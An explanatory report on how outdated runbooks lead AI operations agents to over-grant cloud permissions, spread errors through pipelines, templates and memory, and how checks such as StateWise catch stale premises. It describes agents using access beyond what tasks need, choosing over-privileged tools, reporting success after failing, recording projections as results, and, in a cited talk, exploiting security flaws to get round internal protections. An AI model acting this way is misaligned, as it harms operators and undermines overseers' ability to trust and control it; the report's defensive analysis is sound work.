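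RIVA was tested on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents look for faults in a running cloud application. In some runs, a tool that should have returned logs or measurements returned nothing and gave no error. With a faulty tool, RIVA completed 50.0 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 27.3 per cent for an ordinary agent. With working tools, RIVA completed 43.8 per cent and the ordinary agent 28.0 per cent.

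The researchers attribute most of RIVA's improvement when its tools worked to splitting the work between two agents. Their results cast some doubt on that, because RIVA did no better than the ordinary agent with only one check per property. When three checks were required, RIVA never succeeded, because the benchmark did not offer three different ways to examine the same property.

Two checks help only if they can be wrong independently. If both tools look up node 1 in the same outdated address list, they will both contact the wrong device and report that node 1 is healthy. An empty reply is also easier to spot as an error than a plausible wrong answer, so the benchmark may overstate how well RIVA would handle stale information.

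Even a reliable drift detector would not find the problem in the payments example. Once Terraform has applied the agent's rule, the Terraform file and the live firewall both contain 10.0.0.0/8, so the detector has no difference to report. A difference appears only when somebody narrows the live rule by hand, and the detector then reports the safer setting as the deviation.

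## How does outdated guidance lead to excessive permissions?

An outdated instruction can give a program far more access than it needs if the instruction names a role that has gained rights since it was written. This breaks the rule of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task requires. Outdated information can lead to excessive permissions in three ways: a document recommends a role that has become too broad, a policy becomes too broad even though nobody followed a bad document, or an agent has so much access that it can immediately act on a wrong conclusion.

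### The role in the payments runbook

The payments runbook contains an instruction to attach the role "ops-admin" to the payments job. Suppose when the engineer wrote it, the role could only restart jobs, write logs and fetch the payments database password. An administrator later gave the role full rights so that the operations team could use it for everything.

Suppose also that the job runs on AWS Lambda and can no longer fetch the password. An engineer asks an agent to repair it. The agent finds the runbook and changes one line of a Terraform file:

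```
-  role = aws_iam_role.payments_job.arn
+  role = aws_iam_role.ops_admin.arn
```

The change then takes effect in three steps:

1. **Terraform shows a small change.** The plan ends with "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy". It includes the names of the two roles but not their permissions, because nobody has edited the roles themselves.
2. **AWS checks the agent's credentials.** Anyone who hands a role to a program needs a permission called "iam:PassRole" for that role. The agent has it, so AWS accepts the change. AWS does not check whether the job needs the role.
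3. **The job works again.** It can fetch the password, so the repair looks successful.

From then on, all code in the job runs with administrator rights, and anyone who can change the code can use those rights. The payments developers, who could previously affect only payment records, can now write code that reads the personnel database, creates user accounts or deletes backups. So can the maintainers of any outside library that the job loads. Gaining access beyond what the company intended is called privilege escalation.

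Both the escalation and the damage can happen without an attacker. The agent followed a colleague's instruction, and the developers may not know that they have gained extra permissions. Suppose one of them adds a step that deletes the job's temporary files, but leaves the folder name blank by mistake. Under the old role, AWS would have refused to delete anything outside the job's own storage, but under "ops-admin" the mistake can delete other teams' files.

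A corrected runbook would tell the agent to keep the job's own role and restore its permission to fetch that one password.

### Policies that age

In AWS, a policy lists the actions a role may perform and the resources it may perform them on. A policy can become too broad even if every runbook is correct, as *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes. Cloud providers introduce finer permissions over time, but companies often keep their old, broad policies because rewriting them takes work. Providers also edit the ready-made policies they maintain for customers. In December 2021, AWS accidentally gave one of its support roles permission to read stored files, when it meant to allow access only to information about them.

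Wildcards age too. The entry "s3:*" allows every action in S3, Amazon's storage service, including any that Amazon adds after somebody writes the policy.

To measure excess permissions, Yeboah-Duako and Datta collected public GitHub projects that run on AWS Lambda. Their software finds each call to an AWS service in a program's code, works out which permission the call needs, and compares the result with the policy the developers wrote. Of 789 applications, 376 (47.7 per cent) had more permissions than their code needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

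The gap between the averages is much larger, at 683 permissions granted and 2.4 needed, but most of it comes from the 184 applications with wildcards among their permitted actions. Those applications averaged 2,878 permissions each, compared with about 15 for the rest. The paper also gives a second, lower pair of averages without explaining the difference, so the medians are safer to use.

The payments job's problem also appears in this sample. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found 93 applications with permissions that allow privilege escalation, but only 19 needed those permissions. In 88.6 per cent of the applications, the only policy was one written for the whole application. In one task-management program, a function that only lists tasks also had permission to delete them.

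The study shows how common excess permissions are, but not how many result from outdated policies, because it compares current code with current policy, and a policy may have been too generous from the start. One application had 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never called. The developers may have removed that feature and forgotten the permissions, or never built it. Public projects may also be less carefully secured than a company's payment systems.

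### An agent with its operator's access

An agent that holds its operator's full access can act on an outdated runbook immediately. Agents often get this access because it is the easiest way to connect them. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes a finance executive who gives an agent her own access token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. The agent only needs to check today's meetings, but the token also lets it read all her emails and documents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of token. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, but the token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository its user can reach.

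OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance, lists this problem as "Identity and Privilege Abuse" among the ten main risks for agentic applications. According to Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, the entry covers agents that inherit a user's credentials and reuse them, extend them or pass them to other agents by mistake.

Many agents with broad access choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that most mainstream models often did this, and did so more after the weaker tool had failed temporarily. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of 11 agents made this choice in more than 30 per cent of 544 scenarios. These findings don't concern outdated documents, but engineers look for a repair runbook when something has already failed, which is when agents seem most inclined to choose more powerful tools.

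Broad access can cause harm even when no document is outdated, as it did with the role behind the AWS Cost Explorer outage. In the payments example, the agent's broad access is a separate fault that makes the outdated instruction more harmful. AWS would have rejected the change if the agent had lacked "iam:PassRole" for "ops-admin".

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Suppose a junior developer asked for the repair and is allowed to edit the job's code but not to attach roles. The agent is allowed to attach roles, so it attaches the administrator role to the job. The developer asked in good faith but now has administrator rights through the job.

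The job has become a confused deputy as well. It runs whatever code the developer writes, with the authority of "ops-admin".

Most published examples involve an attacker. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber-security agencies from other countries, describes an agent that installs software updates and can write to every file. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the employee's do. In the payments example, the instruction comes from an outdated runbook instead of a malicious employee.

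One defence is to limit the agent to actions that both it and the person asking may perform:

$$\text{allowed}=A_{\text{agent}}\cap A_{\text{requester}}$$

Here $A_{\text{agent}}$ and $A_{\text{requester}}$ are the sets of actions that the agent and the requester may perform. This would have stopped the junior developer's request, but not the same request from a senior engineer who may attach any role. Senior engineers are often the ones repairing systems at night.

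The agencies also warn against checking permissions only once, when the agent starts. If a company withdraws a permission an hour later, the agent still relies on the old "allow" decision. Checking every call fixes that problem but not the one in the payments job, where AWS would check each call and allow it because "ops-admin" has the rights.

### When an AI tool writes the policy

An agent may write a new policy from a sentence in a document instead of attaching an existing role. Several studies have measured how well models do this, assuming the requirements are current.

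Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4, now an old model, 100 lists of requests to allow or refuse, and the policies it wrote handled 83.8 per cent of the requests correctly on average. The researchers then had an engineer describe 47 existing policies in loose, ordinary English. Most of the policies GPT-4 wrote from those descriptions allowed some requests that the originals refused and refused some that the originals allowed. The researchers inspected these policies and found them too broad. When the engineer used a fixed format that specified the person, action and resource, most of the policies were precise. Runbooks and wiki pages are more like the loose descriptions than the fixed format.

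Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked a Claude model to translate 372 sentences into Rego, a language for access rules. Each sentence stated who may or may not do something. With one direct request per sentence, the model produced code for only 77 of them. They also built a system around the same model that first identifies the person, action, resource and conditions, then writes the code, tests it and returns errors to the model. This system produced code for 206 sentences. The share of all 372 sentences whose code passed every test rose from 15.3 per cent with direct requests to 50.3 per cent with the system.

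For the 77 sentences that both methods translated, the researchers also counted three kinds of rule that matter for security:

| Type of rule | Correct with a direct request | Correct with the staged system |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids an action | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Covers only a person's own records | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Covers only records with a certain status, such as "pending" | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

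The paper's headline figure, a 62.5 per cent error rate on prohibitions with direct requests, comes from five errors in eight cases. The staged system's perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because its designers built in checks for exactly those two conditions.

A typical faulty prohibition refused access by default but contained no rule against the forbidden action. This may block the action until another rule allows it, because nothing overrides that rule. In other cases the model dropped a condition, so a permission for "the assigned nurse" became one for every nurse. Code with either error can still compile.

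These are translation errors, and an outdated document would add a different kind of error. A model that correctly translates "the payments job may use everything in ops-admin" will still write an excessive grant. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's system would not detect the error, because it derives both the code and the tests from that sentence.

An agent could instead read the role's current policy and judge whether it is too broad. That is easy for "ops-admin", whose policy now allows everything, but harder for a policy with exceptions. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested whether models could tell which requests an AWS policy allows. They used 587 policies and 20 requests for each, half of which the policy allowed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were right 59 to 68 per cent of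 the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They described the same policies fluently and consistently, so a convincing explanation is little evidence that a model can correctly identify what a policy allows. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Several remedies limit the agent's own access, and official guidance supports them in general terms. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk tasks. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. NIST does not have an answer yet. According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing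 Standards for Agent Identity*, it received more than 600 formal responses and was presenting its next steps in November.

A company can give the agent a separate identity, with its own account and permissions instead of an employee's. Administrators can then see in the logs which changes the agent made, and narrow its access without affecting anyone else. However, they have another set of permissions to review, and these can also become outdated. A company might let its agent hand out only roles from an approved list. If "ops-admin" was harmless when it was added but no longer is, the agent can still hand it out until someone updates the list. The six agencies warn that an outdated list like this can give an agent more access than anyone intended.

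**Read-only access by default** lets the agent look up the current rights of "ops-admin", which would show that the instruction is outdated, but prevents it from attaching the role. An engineer then has to make every change, which slows down urgent repairs. The agent still needs limits on what it may read, because read access can include passwords and customer data. Read-only access also doesn't stop an engineer from granting outdated permissions on the agent's advice. The exposure at Meta also came about through an engineer acting on an agent's advice. Booth and colleagues' project does not cover systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions.

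**Short-lived grants.** The agent receives extra permissions for one task and loses them when the time is up. Parkinson and colleagues propose an elaborate version. Each agent has a small set of permanent permissions and can buy more for a limited time from a budget that refills. Reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a combination of properties that the company forbids, by the factor

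$$s=\frac{1}{1-\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent's session already has. One such combination is reading untrusted text, seeing sensitive data, and being able to change things or send data out. With one of these three properties the factor is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third. The agent sees the prices while it plans, so it can choose a cheaper action or give up permissions that it no longer needs.

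Nobody has tested the full design. It needs a new component to issue and withdraw credentials, and somebody has to set the weights and limits. If their records still describe "ops-admin" as a minor maintenance role, they will set its weight too low.

Some evidence suggests that showing agents this information helps. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the 544 scenarios on eight models with each tool's power and cost added to its description. The models chose overly powerful tools up to 19.3 percentage points less often, which halved the rate, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. Agents still often chose badly, so the paper describes showing privilege as a complement to enforced limits.

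A short-lived grant has a more serious gap in the payments example. Suppose the agent receives "iam:PassRole" for ten minutes, attaches "ops-admin" to the payments job and loses the permission on schedule. The job keeps the role because the time limit applies only to the agent's own access. A time limit on the job's role would solve this, but a payments job that runs every night needs some role permanently.

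### Comparing access before and after a change

Another remedy leaves the agent's access alone and examines the result. Let $A_{\text{old}}$ be the set of requests allowed before a change and $A_{\text{new}}$ the set allowed afterwards. Software can calculate

$$\text{added}=A_{\text{new}}\setminus A_{\text{old}},\qquad \text{removed}=A_{\text{old}}\setminus A_{\text{new}}$$

by turning both policies into logical formulas and looking for requests that satisfy one but not the other. For the payments job, the added set would contain almost every action on every resource in the company's account, which a reviewer could hardly overlook.

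Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that describes these sets in readable form. An exact description can run to thousands of characters, so a language model shortens it. The software then measures how closely the short version matches the exact one and discards it if the match is too poor.

Forty-one graduate students and software engineers took part in a test of the tool. One task used a policy with several narrow statements and one statement that opened all the company's storage. When participants read the policy itself, 25 of the 41 correctly described what it allowed, and with the tool all 41 did. In another task, participants compared two versions of a policy and listed what had changed. Without the tool, only 18 correctly answered that the new version added nothing, and 16 that it removed nothing. With the tool, these numbers rose to 39 and 38.

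In the second result, the two versions allowed exactly the same requests, so it shows that people see changes that are not there. It does not show whether they would miss a dangerous change. Everybody also did the tasks first without the tool and then with it, so practice may explain part of the improvement, although the researchers calculate that it is unlikely to explain most of it.

The comparison takes about six seconds for an AWS policy, though it timed out on 26 of 546 pairs. The larger burden is that someone has to decide whether each added permission is justified.

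In the payments example, the agent replaced one role with another without editing any policy, so a tool that compares old and new policy files would report no change. To catch the change, the tool has to work out what the job itself could do before and after the replacement.

The comparison also misses grants that become excessive later. If the payments job had used "ops-admin" from the beginning, the dangerous change would have been the one that gave the role administrator rights. A comparison of that change would list the role's new rights, but the reviewer would also need to know that the payments job used the role. In the runbook example, the reviewer could not have known this, because at the time the only connection between the role and the job was a sentence in the runbook.

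Yeboah-Duako and Datta compare a policy with the code that uses it, which can find such old grants because it doesn't require an earlier version. Their analysis took a little over three minutes per application on average. However, it can remove permissions that a program needs, because it misses calls made through some outside libraries. They tested the reduced permissions on 31 functions from four applications and traced one failure to a permission that the analysis had wrongly removed.

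## How does one mistaken change spread through pipelines and admin tools?

A mistaken change spreads when many systems take their settings from the same file, or when software keeps reapplying those settings. A release pipeline has several checks, but most compare the change with other things the company has written down, which may contain the same error.

### From proposal to running system

Suppose the payments agent submits its firewall rule as a pull request instead of applying it directly. The rule then goes through six stages.

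| Stage | What happens | What the check compares |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent submits the edited file and a description | Nothing yet |
| Automated tests | The pipeline runs the repository's tests and scanners | The change with expectations that somebody wrote earlier |
| Merge | A reviewer approves the change | The change with its description and the reviewer's own knowledge |
| Plan | Terraform lists what it will alter | The files with the live resources |
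| Apply | Terraform makes the change | The request with the permissions of Terraform's credentials |
| Controller | Software keeps the live system as the files describe it | The live system with the merged files |

The pipeline will stop the rule only if the reviewer knows and remembers that contractors have joined the network, a fact that isn't in the pull request.

### Tests can repeat the document's error

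Suppose an engineer used the runbook to write a test that requires the payments database to accept connections from 10.0.0.0/8. The unsafe rule passes this test but the corrected rule fails, so an agent that tries the corrected rule first may widen it until the test passes.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes real failures of this kind in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 unit tests. One function looked for a file in three places, but the file was stored elsewhere on the live machine. The tests passed because their sample files followed the same wrong assumption, and the function ran without its filter for five days. Wu recorded 22 incidents over eight weeks, and people found about 70 per cent of them by noticing something odd in the system's output. The tests caught almost none, partly because a fault that a test catches never becomes an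 incident. Wu does not present any of the incidents as a case of outdated documentation.

The risk is greater when an agent writes both the change and the test. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents extended programs in stages, and hidden tests judged each stage. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8 per cent of stages, but only 52.7 per cent of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4 per cent for all stages. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5 per cent. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that generates tests and code together. In most of the system's failures, the code passed the generated tests but failed the repository's own. An agent that took both its firewall rule and its test from the payments runbook would get the same false reassurance.

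### A controller can undo the emergency fix

Terraform can undo a manual fix only when a person or a schedule starts it, whereas a controller runs all the time. *Controllers*, a page in the manual for the cluster software Kubernetes, compares one to a thermostat, which keeps moving a room towards the set temperature. Argo CD does this for a whole Git repository, comparing the merged files with a Kubernetes cluster every three minutes by default and applying any differences to the cluster.

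If the payments database ran on Kubernetes, the firewall rule would be a network policy in one of those files. Suppose an engineer notices the contractors' access at night and narrows the live policy by hand. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, what happens next depends on a setting called self-heal:

- If self-heal is off, which is the default, the manual fix does not trigger a sync. The next commit does, even if it concerns something else, and the wide policy returns.
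- If self-heal is on, Argo CD tries to restore the merged version after about five seconds.

The engineer cannot use Argo CD's rollback command while automated sync is on, so the lasting repair is to correct the file in Git. Reverting the agent's commit may not be enough, because automated sync doesn't by default delete resources that have been removed from the files. If the agent added the wide policy as a new resource, the revert removes it from Git but leaves it active in the cluster. Kubernetes combines the permissions of all its network policies, so the contractors keep their access until somebody deletes the policy.

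These defaults make sense because accidental deletion can be worse than a leftover resource. When the merged file is right, self-heal is also a safeguard. For example, it would close a port that somebody had opened during an outage and forgotten.

### Shared templates

No public incident report appears to trace an error from outdated documentation through a pipeline into several systems. In the closest case, Amazon said its systems had let the wiki error spread too far but did not explain how. How such an error could spread therefore has to be inferred from other kinds of mistakes.

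The most obvious way a mistaken change spreads is through a shared template. Wu reports that an automated tool added the same new line to eight job scripts but left out another line that the new one needed, so the new code failed in all eight. A guard designed to let the jobs continue after an error skipped the failed code, and every test passed. Two days earlier, the developers had fixed the same omission in one place.

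A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a template matters. Assume that:

- the payments rule enters a template used by 40 services;
- each service redeploys every 15 minutes with the latest template, and the redeployments are evenly spread;
- somebody finds the error after two hours.

After $t$ minutes, the number of services with the rule is

$$N(t)=\min\left(40,\ \frac{40\,t}{15}\right)$$

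Now compare an engineer who follows the same runbook by hand and finishes one service every 20 minutes:

$$H(t)=\min\left(40,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t}{20}\right\rfloor\right)$$

| Time since the start | Services changed through the template | Services changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 27 | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 40 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 3 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 6 |

The engineer would need 13 hours and 20 minutes to reach all 40 services, and could notice the problem at each one.

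The template also spreads the correction quickly. If somebody fixes it at the two-hour mark, all 40 services are corrected 15 minutes later, while the engineer needs another two hours to reverse six changes in the same order. In both cases, each affected service has the wrong rule for two hours. The total exposure is 80 service-hours through the template and 12 by hand, only because the template changed more services.

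Finding the error after one hour instead of two would halve the template's total exposure but would still leave all 40 services affected. Somebody has to find the error in the first 15 minutes to limit the number of services affected.

This compares editing a template with changing services manually, not AI tools with people. An engineer's edit to the template would reach 40 services just as fast. Many teams also pin each service to a specific version of a template, which would slow both the spread of a mistake and its correction.

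### Sessions that load the same file

An outdated instruction file can spread an error even without a template. Agents tend to leave the file uncorrected, so each new session can repeat the mistake in a different place. If the file covers several repositories, the result is a series of small pull requests, perhaps sent to different reviewers who each see only one. Reverting one does not undo the others.

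Having a second agent review the change may not help if it loads the same file, because it would check the change against the outdated instruction that produced it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Admin tools that act at once

Companies also have internal tools that change a live system without a pull request or a pipeline. A common one is the feature flag, which turns part of a program on or off without a new release. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a flag turned on one morning. At 10 p.m. an engineer learned that about 44 tests on a new service were not running, and Claude traced the problem to the flag. A colleague turned it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the rules skipping the tests were gone. The incident shows that both an error and its repair can take effect immediately, although it did not involve an outdated document or a mistake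 by an AI tool.

An agent may not know that it is operating such a switch. In one of Wu's incidents, an agent saved "task complete" notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software treated any text in that file as a command to answer with a short acknowledgement code, which another component removed from outgoing messages. The user received no replies for 13 hours. The agent had misunderstood what the file did, and its change reached the live system without a test or review.

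An admin tool can also spread an error if one call accepts many targets. For example, if a tool attaches a role to every job labeled "payments", an agent following the outdated runbook could give "ops-admin" to all of them in one command, and the only record might be a line in a log.

### Agents that write their conclusions back

An agent can also copy an error into the documentation that the next agent will read. After opening the database port, the payments agent might add "Applied today; the job connects again" to the runbook. The note is true, but it makes an outdated instruction look recently tested, and the edit gives the page a new date.

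Some companies encourage agents to write in this way. Anthropic's on-call agent records each resolved incident in a file called lessons.md and reads that file at the start of every investigation. When a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into the agent's standing instructions. This helps if the lesson is right. One lesson, for example, is to look at live data before drawing conclusions from a configuration file. But if an agent applied the same outdated fix in several incidents, that would also look like a recurring pattern.

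*Beyond Memory* (Moreira and Sweet, 2026) reports a case from a research wiki that agents maintain. Agents had recorded projections as measured results, so two experiments each appeared to have answered all 20 of their questions. An audit found evidence for only 14 answers in one and 12 in the other. The wiki now requires agents to take numbers from a script's output. Each log entry also names the person and agent behind it, which helps trace errors but does not prevent them.

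Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. A faulty rule influences an agent's actions, those actions are recorded, and a model later derives a new rule with the same fault from the record. Deleting the original rule may not be enough, because the record and the second rule remain.

One study compared agents that stored only records of past tasks with agents that also stored rules derived from those records. It tested three models on tasks involving simulated households, online shopping and science experiments. Adding the rules lowered success in seven of the nine comparisons. With Llama-4-Scout, success on the science tasks fell from 20.0 to 7.2 per cent, but with Gemma-4-31B-it the rules helped in two of three comparisons. The results are consistent with error reproduction, though the extra text may also have distracted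 the weaker models. The study proposes keeping the records, deriving fresh guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. This method gave the best result of the eight tested in seven of nine cases.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied how such a collection of notes develops over time if nobody can delete anything. Let $f$ be the share of false notes, $n$ the number of notes, and $G(f)$ the probability that the agent's next note is false. On average, each step changes the share by about

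$$\Delta f\approx\frac{G(f)-f}{n}$$

The share of false notes rises if the agent's new notes are false more often than the existing ones. Each new note changes that share less as notes accumulate, so the outcome depends largely on the early ones. Of 220 runs that began with 90 per cent false notes, about 3.6 per cent ended in the middle range, and the rest ended mostly clean or mostly false. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, ended with mostly false notes in all 20 of its runs.

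One plausible safeguard, accepting only notes that agreed with the existing ones, raised the false share to 99.3 per cent because most existing notes were false and the software rejected corrections to them. Labelling each note's source made no difference unless the label was related to whether the note was true.

Chen and colleagues used artificial worlds and make no claim about how common the problem is in practice. They also chose the notes for the agent at random. Choosing them by similarity, as most real systems do, changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points.

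### Should agents answer the alerts?

This matters more if agents can repair live systems with nobody watching. Software companies usually keep an engineer "on call" to answer alerts at any hour. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should take over as first responders. He says alert thresholds, dashboards and runbooks exist because human attention is scarce, whereas an agent can investigate every alert with little effort, including weak signals that nobody would wake an engineer for. Since agents now write so much code, teams that leave repairs to people will be limited by how fast they can work out what broke.

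Tane is building a company on this idea, but his proposal has more safeguards than its title suggests. An agent would page an engineer when it encounters something new. It would usually submit its repair as a pull request, with evidence attached, for an engineer to accept or reject, although he also allows for automated fixes. Before any change merges, an agent would test it against live traffic and the system's actual layout. He advises teams to start with one noisy alert and read-only access, and to compare the agent's conclusions with their own for two weeks.

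Anthropic's experience supports part of his case. For several months, Claude has been the first responder for failures in the company's release pipeline. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and an engineer still reviews and merges the fixes it proposes. Anthropic sells this product and does not publish how often the first analysis was wrong.

A day after Tane's article, Hochstein (2026) replied in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that an on-call agent is a form of control automation, like an autopilot. A controller must be complex to handle many different situations, which is why agents look promising for this work. But that complexity also makes the controller hard to understand, and he argues that unexpected behaviour by complex control systems contributes to the worst failures, such as the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing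 737 MAX accidents. Another difficulty is that agents do not behave as a colleague would. Hochstein cites an OpenAI talk about agents that used previously unknown security flaws to get round internal protections and finish their task.

He accepts that agents will resolve many incidents, but he worries about the one they cannot resolve. In that case, the agents' attempts at repair make the incident worse, and people join only after several attempts have failed. They then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents changed, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

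This is a prediction, and he gives no example of it happening. The two writers also assume that agents have different permissions. An agent that can only open pull requests cannot make an outage worse without a person's approval, but Hochstein's scenario requires agents that can act alone. Their main disagreement is about whether an agent will know when to ask for help. The calendar and mail experiments support Hochstein on this point, since agents with outdated experience usually reported success when they had failed, and an agent that thinks it has finished has no reason to page anyone.

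AWS research reported in *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) suggests that agents that reason for a long time without checking the live environment form assumptions that gradually diverge from it, then issue commands based on them. An outdated runbook would give an agent a wrong assumption from the start. If an agent then repairs a setting by hand and the Argo CD controller restores the old one five seconds later, the agent may conclude that its diagnosis was wrong and try something more drastic.

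### A test on a system that keeps changing

Most tests of operations agents present one fault at a time in a fresh system. On one such test, the best agents repaired up to 78.5 per cent of faults. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made the task more like continuous work. It ran three demonstration applications, with 11, 20 and 41 services, under constant simulated traffic. About 60 faults arrived over an hour at an increasing rate, so on average around six were active at once. Some faults came from code changes that had passed the service's automated tests and the normal release pipeline. The agent woke every two minutes, read the alerts and could use 19 tools, for example to search logs, restart a service or deploy a patch.

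Each fault was worth up to three points, which could be earned only in order: $a$ for grouping its alerts correctly, $b$ for finding the cause, and $c$ for repairing it.

$$\text{Score}=\frac{100}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\frac{a_f+a_f b_f+a_f b_f c_f}{3}$$

$F$ is the set of faults. Attempting a forbidden action, such as reading a protected password, would have halved the score, but no agent did so.

Keep-agent, which groups alerts with fixed rules and calls a language model once each time it wakes, scored highest of the ten methods, with 41.3. A simple script with no language model came second with 33.5. The next table shows that script and four methods that used the model Kimi K2.5. Traffic counts as degraded if requests fail or take longer than 2.5 seconds, and 100 per cent is the amount of degraded traffic when nobody acts.

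| Method | Score | Actions in three runs | Faults repaired | Degraded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 41.3 | 69 | 1.7% | 92% |
| Script without a model | 33.5 | 179 | 2.4% | 111% |
| ORBIT | 25.6 | 0 | 0% | 93% |
| RAG | 23.5 | 68 | 0% | 151% |
| OpsMem | 19.8 | 5 | 0% | 124% |

In the last column, three of these methods left users worse off than doing nothing, which seems to support Hochstein. But ORBIT differed from the no-action run by 7 points without ever acting, and OpsMem differed by 24 after only five actions, so either those five did great damage or much of the variation is chance. RAG's 151 per cent is harder to attribute to chance, and nearly half of its actions were on services with no active fault. With another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, RAG brought degraded traffic down to 94 per cent.

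The low repair rates are partly due to the time limit, because the benchmark removed each fault after only 4 to 12 minutes. In one run, Claude Code found the right service, tried two configuration changes that did not help and had a third refused. It reached the correct rollback two minutes before the fault ended, which was too late to count. In shorter runs, faults stayed until the end. One agent repaired 50 per cent of them when there were five and 18 per cent when there were ten, compared with 0.6 per cent in the long runs. Tian and colleagues also chose inexpensive models over the strongest ones.

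SRE-Marathon tests whether agents can keep up with a changing system, but not whether an outdated document misleads them. The RAG method retrieved live logs and traces instead of wiki pages. Each fault also started in a single service, so the results cannot show how many services an agent would spread one wrong instruction to. Researchers could measure this by giving agents an outdated runbook and a shared template, then counting the services that change before anyone notices.

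## Which checks catch a stale premise before a change is made?

A check can catch a stale premise if it compares the premise with something that changed when the system did, such as a role's live permissions or what the person who admitted the contractors knows. Most checks that operations teams use examine the proposed change instead, which may look ordinary even when the premise is stale. StateWise, a system built by Peng and colleagues, traces a proposed change back to the records behind it.

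### How StateWise traces an action to a record

Peng and colleagues first looked for cases where an agent kept acting on an old fact despite contrary evidence. They sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents. A language model marked 60 possible cases, and the researchers kept 40 after checking the cited passages and their order. These 40 are candidates, not confirmed failures, and they come mainly from one family of agents.

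StateWise runs after an agent has proposed an action and before anything executes:

1. **Find the record.** StateWise removes or alters one stored record at a time, keeps everything else the same, and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the record is "decision-critical".
2. **Verify it.** If software can observe the fact, StateWise takes a read-only look at the live system. If the record concerns what a developer wants, StateWise sends that developer a specific question.
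3. **Repair it.** StateWise replaces the wrong value in the agent's memory and keeps the old one as history. The correction applies only where the evidence supports it, for example to one branch and not to every branch.
4. **Replan.** The agent plans again from the corrected record.
5. **Check again.** StateWise compares the new action with the verified records, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If it could not settle a record that matters, it stops.

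In symbols, a record $r$ is decision-critical if

$$P(T, I_r(S))\neq P(T,S)$$

where $P$ is the agent's planner, $T$ is the task, $S$ is the set of retrieved records, and $I_r(S)$ is the same set with only $r$ removed or altered. A decision-critical record may be perfectly correct, which is why StateWise has to verify it. The test narrows the work to records that affect the action.

For example, an agent has recorded a branch as unprotected and proposes a forced overwrite. Because the proposal depends on that record, StateWise checks the branch's current settings, finds that it is now protected, and corrects the record. The agent then opens a pull request instead.

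### What one wrong record did

The main experiment used GPT-5.6-sol as the planner in 150 cases. The agent had to act in 125 of them and stop in the other 25. An outcome counted as correct if the agent acted or stopped as required without breaking a safety rule.

| Condition | Correct outcomes | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| All records correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| One record corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
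| That record deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted record, plain approval | 36.0% | 0% |
| Corrupted record, approval with the agent's reasons | 40.7% | 0% |
| Corrupted record, StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the record prevented most of the unsafe actions, but the agent then lacked a fact it needed. StateWise did better than an agent whose records were all correct, so it apparently also prevented some mistakes unrelated to the planted error.

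With plain approval, the agent completed only 23.2 per cent of tasks that required action. Rejecting a bad proposal protects the system but doesn't tell the agent which of its assumptions is wrong. Adding the agent's reasons helped only slightly, perhaps because reasons based on a wrong record can sound sensible.

Peng and colleagues also tried reminding the agent to refresh its information. The agent did so in 105 of 150 cases, and ended with 42.0 per cent correct outcomes and 15.3 per cent unsafe actions. These figures probably come from another set of 150 cases, with 105 actions and 45 stops, on which StateWise reached 88.7 per cent. They should be compared with that result, not the 93.3 per cent in the table. The agent chose when and what to refresh, so it could easily refresh the wrong thing. Xu and Wu's one-sentence rule about trusting the code worked far better, probably because their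 agents had to open the relevant code anyway.

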